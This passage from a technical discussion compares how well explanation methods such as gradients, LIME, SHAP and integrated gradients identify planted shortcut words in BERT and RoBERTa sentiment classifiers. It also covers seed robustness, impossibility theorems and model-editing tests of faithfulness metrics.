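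The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging BERT's gradient over the embedding, instead of taking the norm, reduced precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the mask-token baseline used in the table with a zero vector reduced precision on the same shortcut from 0.71 to 0.29. LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning uses the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

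### Planted answers and removal scores

Zhou and Shah measured removal scores and success on planted answers, but on different classifiers. To plant the answers, they first gave every training text a random label, so that its original words carried no information about the label. They then added a single word such as *terrible* or *excellent*, added a whole sentence such as "A total waste of time.", or replaced common words according to the label, such as changing every article to *a* for one label and *the* for the other. The first column below repeats the test on the ordinary classifier, and the others show precision on classifiers trained with clues for both labels.

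| Method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary classifier | Planted word | Planted sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.327 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

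SHAP estimates each word's average effect over many combinations of the other words. Excluding random scores leaves six methods, which form 15 pairs. Comprehensiveness and precision on planted sentences rank seven pairs in the same order and seven in opposite orders, with one tie, so comprehensiveness does not indicate which method better finds the planted sentence. On replaced words, the two measures agree on ten pairs and disagree on five.

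The disagreement could come from the comparison between classifiers, and a cleaner study would compute comprehensiveness on the retrained ones. The planted answer may also be wrong, because a classifier can recognise "A total waste of time." from *waste* alone. An explanation that highlights only *waste* would then be faithful but lose precision for omitting *of*.

Zhou and Shah suggest a third reason, which is that when both labels have a planted sentence, removing it leaves a text with no clue, a kind of text the classifier never saw in training. When they planted sentences for only one label, removing the sentence turned the text into a normal example of the other label, so the removal score measured the right thing. In that test, the beam search had the best precision of all, at 0.92.

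The gradient norm has the most puzzling results. It finds planted shortcuts in BERT almost perfectly, but on RoBERTa only random scores have worse comprehensiveness. The norm has no sign, so in an ordinary review with both praise and complaints, it may rank words highly even when they oppose the prediction. A planted shortcut token always supports the label, so the missing sign does no harm. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when the shortcut contradicted the original review, but the classifier had already learned to follow the shortcut regardless of the other words. Both tests may therefore be right, and a developer looking for a hidden shortcut in BERT could reasonably choose the norm despite its poor comprehensiveness.

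Planted answers could also test the measures directly. An evaluator would give a measure the correct ranking and a plausible wrong one, and count how often the correct one gets the better score. Such pairs would be much better for measuring diagnosticity than pairs based on random scores. But the planting has to suit the test. In the data of Bastings and colleagues, five-sixths of the training texts are unaltered or keep their original labels, so the classifier can still recognise sentiment. If a favourable review contains the token for positive, removing the token leaves the praise, and the classifier will probably still predict positive. On balanced data, the token agrees with the review in about half the texts, and in those even a correct explanation would get a low comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah avoid this problem by using random labels.

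### From planted clues to ordinary text

A method's success at finding planted clues is only weak evidence that it explains ordinary predictions well. A shortcut token determines the label completely, whereas an ordinary review contains many weaker clues that can reinforce or contradict one another. The classifier may process the two kinds of text differently, and it must do so if it ignores everything else when the token is present. The tests also establish only which words should rank highest, so they can't show whether a method orders the other words correctly, for example whether it should score *moving* above *superb*.

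Failure is more informative, because if a method can't find a token that always determines the label, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler influence in the same network. But it is still a result about one network, and Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment once, on English texts with two labels. They also recommend the gradient norm only to people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label.

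### Two classifiers with the same predictions

Two classifiers that ought to have the same explanation also provide a known answer. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tests pairs of classifiers that were built on the same pretrained network and fine-tuned on the same data, and that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top. The study used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four data sets, and compared explanations only for texts on which both classifiers predicted the same label.

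To compare two explanations, the researchers took the top 25% of tokens from each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. As a percentage, the result is 100 for identical sets and about 14 for random ones. They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained version whose added layers still had random values. The table shows averages over all 16 combinations of network and data set.

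| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

An overlap of 56 means that the two explanations share about 72% of their top tokens. For plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, the overlap between two trained classifiers was hardly larger than the overlap between a trained and an untrained one. Only SHAP clearly separated the two cases.

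Two classifiers that almost always predict the same label may rely on different words, so different explanations are not necessarily a failure. For "a moving superb film", one classifier might rely on *moving* and the other on *superb*, and faithful explanations would then differ. The study counts such differences as failures because it treats the classifiers as functionally equivalent. However, it bases this test on an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues that requires equal attributions only when two networks give equal outputs on all inputs, including every shortened text. The study itself suggests redundant words as a possible cause of the differences.

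Ju and colleagues showed that a model can switch to different evidence without changing its answer. They trained a sentiment model in two stages, in which the first stage picks 20% of the words and the second receives only those, so the words available for the decision were known. They then deliberately searched for worst cases, in which a slightly altered text kept the same label but changed the picked words as much as possible. With 10% of the words altered, they found a version that shared no picked words with the original for 31.8% of texts.

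The researchers also replaced words in order of importance until the label changed. Even on an untrained classifier, every method needed fewer replacements than random scores did, and on SST-2 with BERT, SHAP needed about half as many. The study counts this as a failure too, but only the untrained classifier's added layers are random. It still computes its output from the words, so a faithful explanation of that output should beat random scores. The finding is a better argument against using random scores as the standard, because a method can beat them on a classifier that has learned nothing about the task.

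### What the impossibility results rule out

Some questions about a model can't be answered even with exact attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models includes the ones constructed in the proof.

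Under these assumptions, a feature's score can take any value, regardless of how the model responds to small changes in that feature. Suppose a model has a single input between 0 and 1, the baseline is 0, and the actual input is 1. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the actual input, completeness forces the score to be 0.8. But as the input increases, the output might rise steadily to 0.8, or it might rise to 0.9 and then fall to 0.8. A small reduction in the input lowers the output in the first case and raises it in the second. Someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess which case applies.

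The theorem is about small changes near the input, while a removal test makes a large change by taking out a whole word. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that integrated gradients will choose the wrong words to remove. It also concerns conclusions drawn from the attribution alone, and an evaluator who removes a word and reruns the classifier gains new information.

Attribution scores can also fail to reflect the effects of removal. Edin and colleagues' OR and AND models received identical Shapley–Shubik scores, even though removing features affects the two models differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes the related claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information, but its examples are tree ensembles and a form of linear regression, not text classifiers.

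### Diagnosticity with edited models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, study explanations written in sentences. They improve on random explanations, which would be too easy to reject in this setting, by editing facts in a language model. They edit one model to make Berlin the capital of France, and another to make it London. Both models should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first model but not the second, even though the Berlin and London explanations are both fluent and lead to the same answer.

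They tested seven measures on two models and four tasks, ranging from fact-checking to multi-step reasoning. Only one measure scored above 0.50 on every task with both models. It rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and its lead was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. Another measure, which replaces the written reasoning with dots and records how far the prediction changes, had a diagnosticity of 0.824 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.280 for Gemma 2 on the fact-checking task. Measures with only two possible scores did worst, partly because of ties, as with single-word flips. For a measure that cuts the reasoning short, recording the change in probability instead of the change in answer raised diagnosticity on fact-checking from 0.030 to 0.752.

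The known answers are reliable only if the model edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. For fact-checking it nearly always was, but on a task about analogies between countries and their capitals, it was less than half the time. Many of the edits for that task had probably failed, which could explain a measure's low diagnosticity on it.
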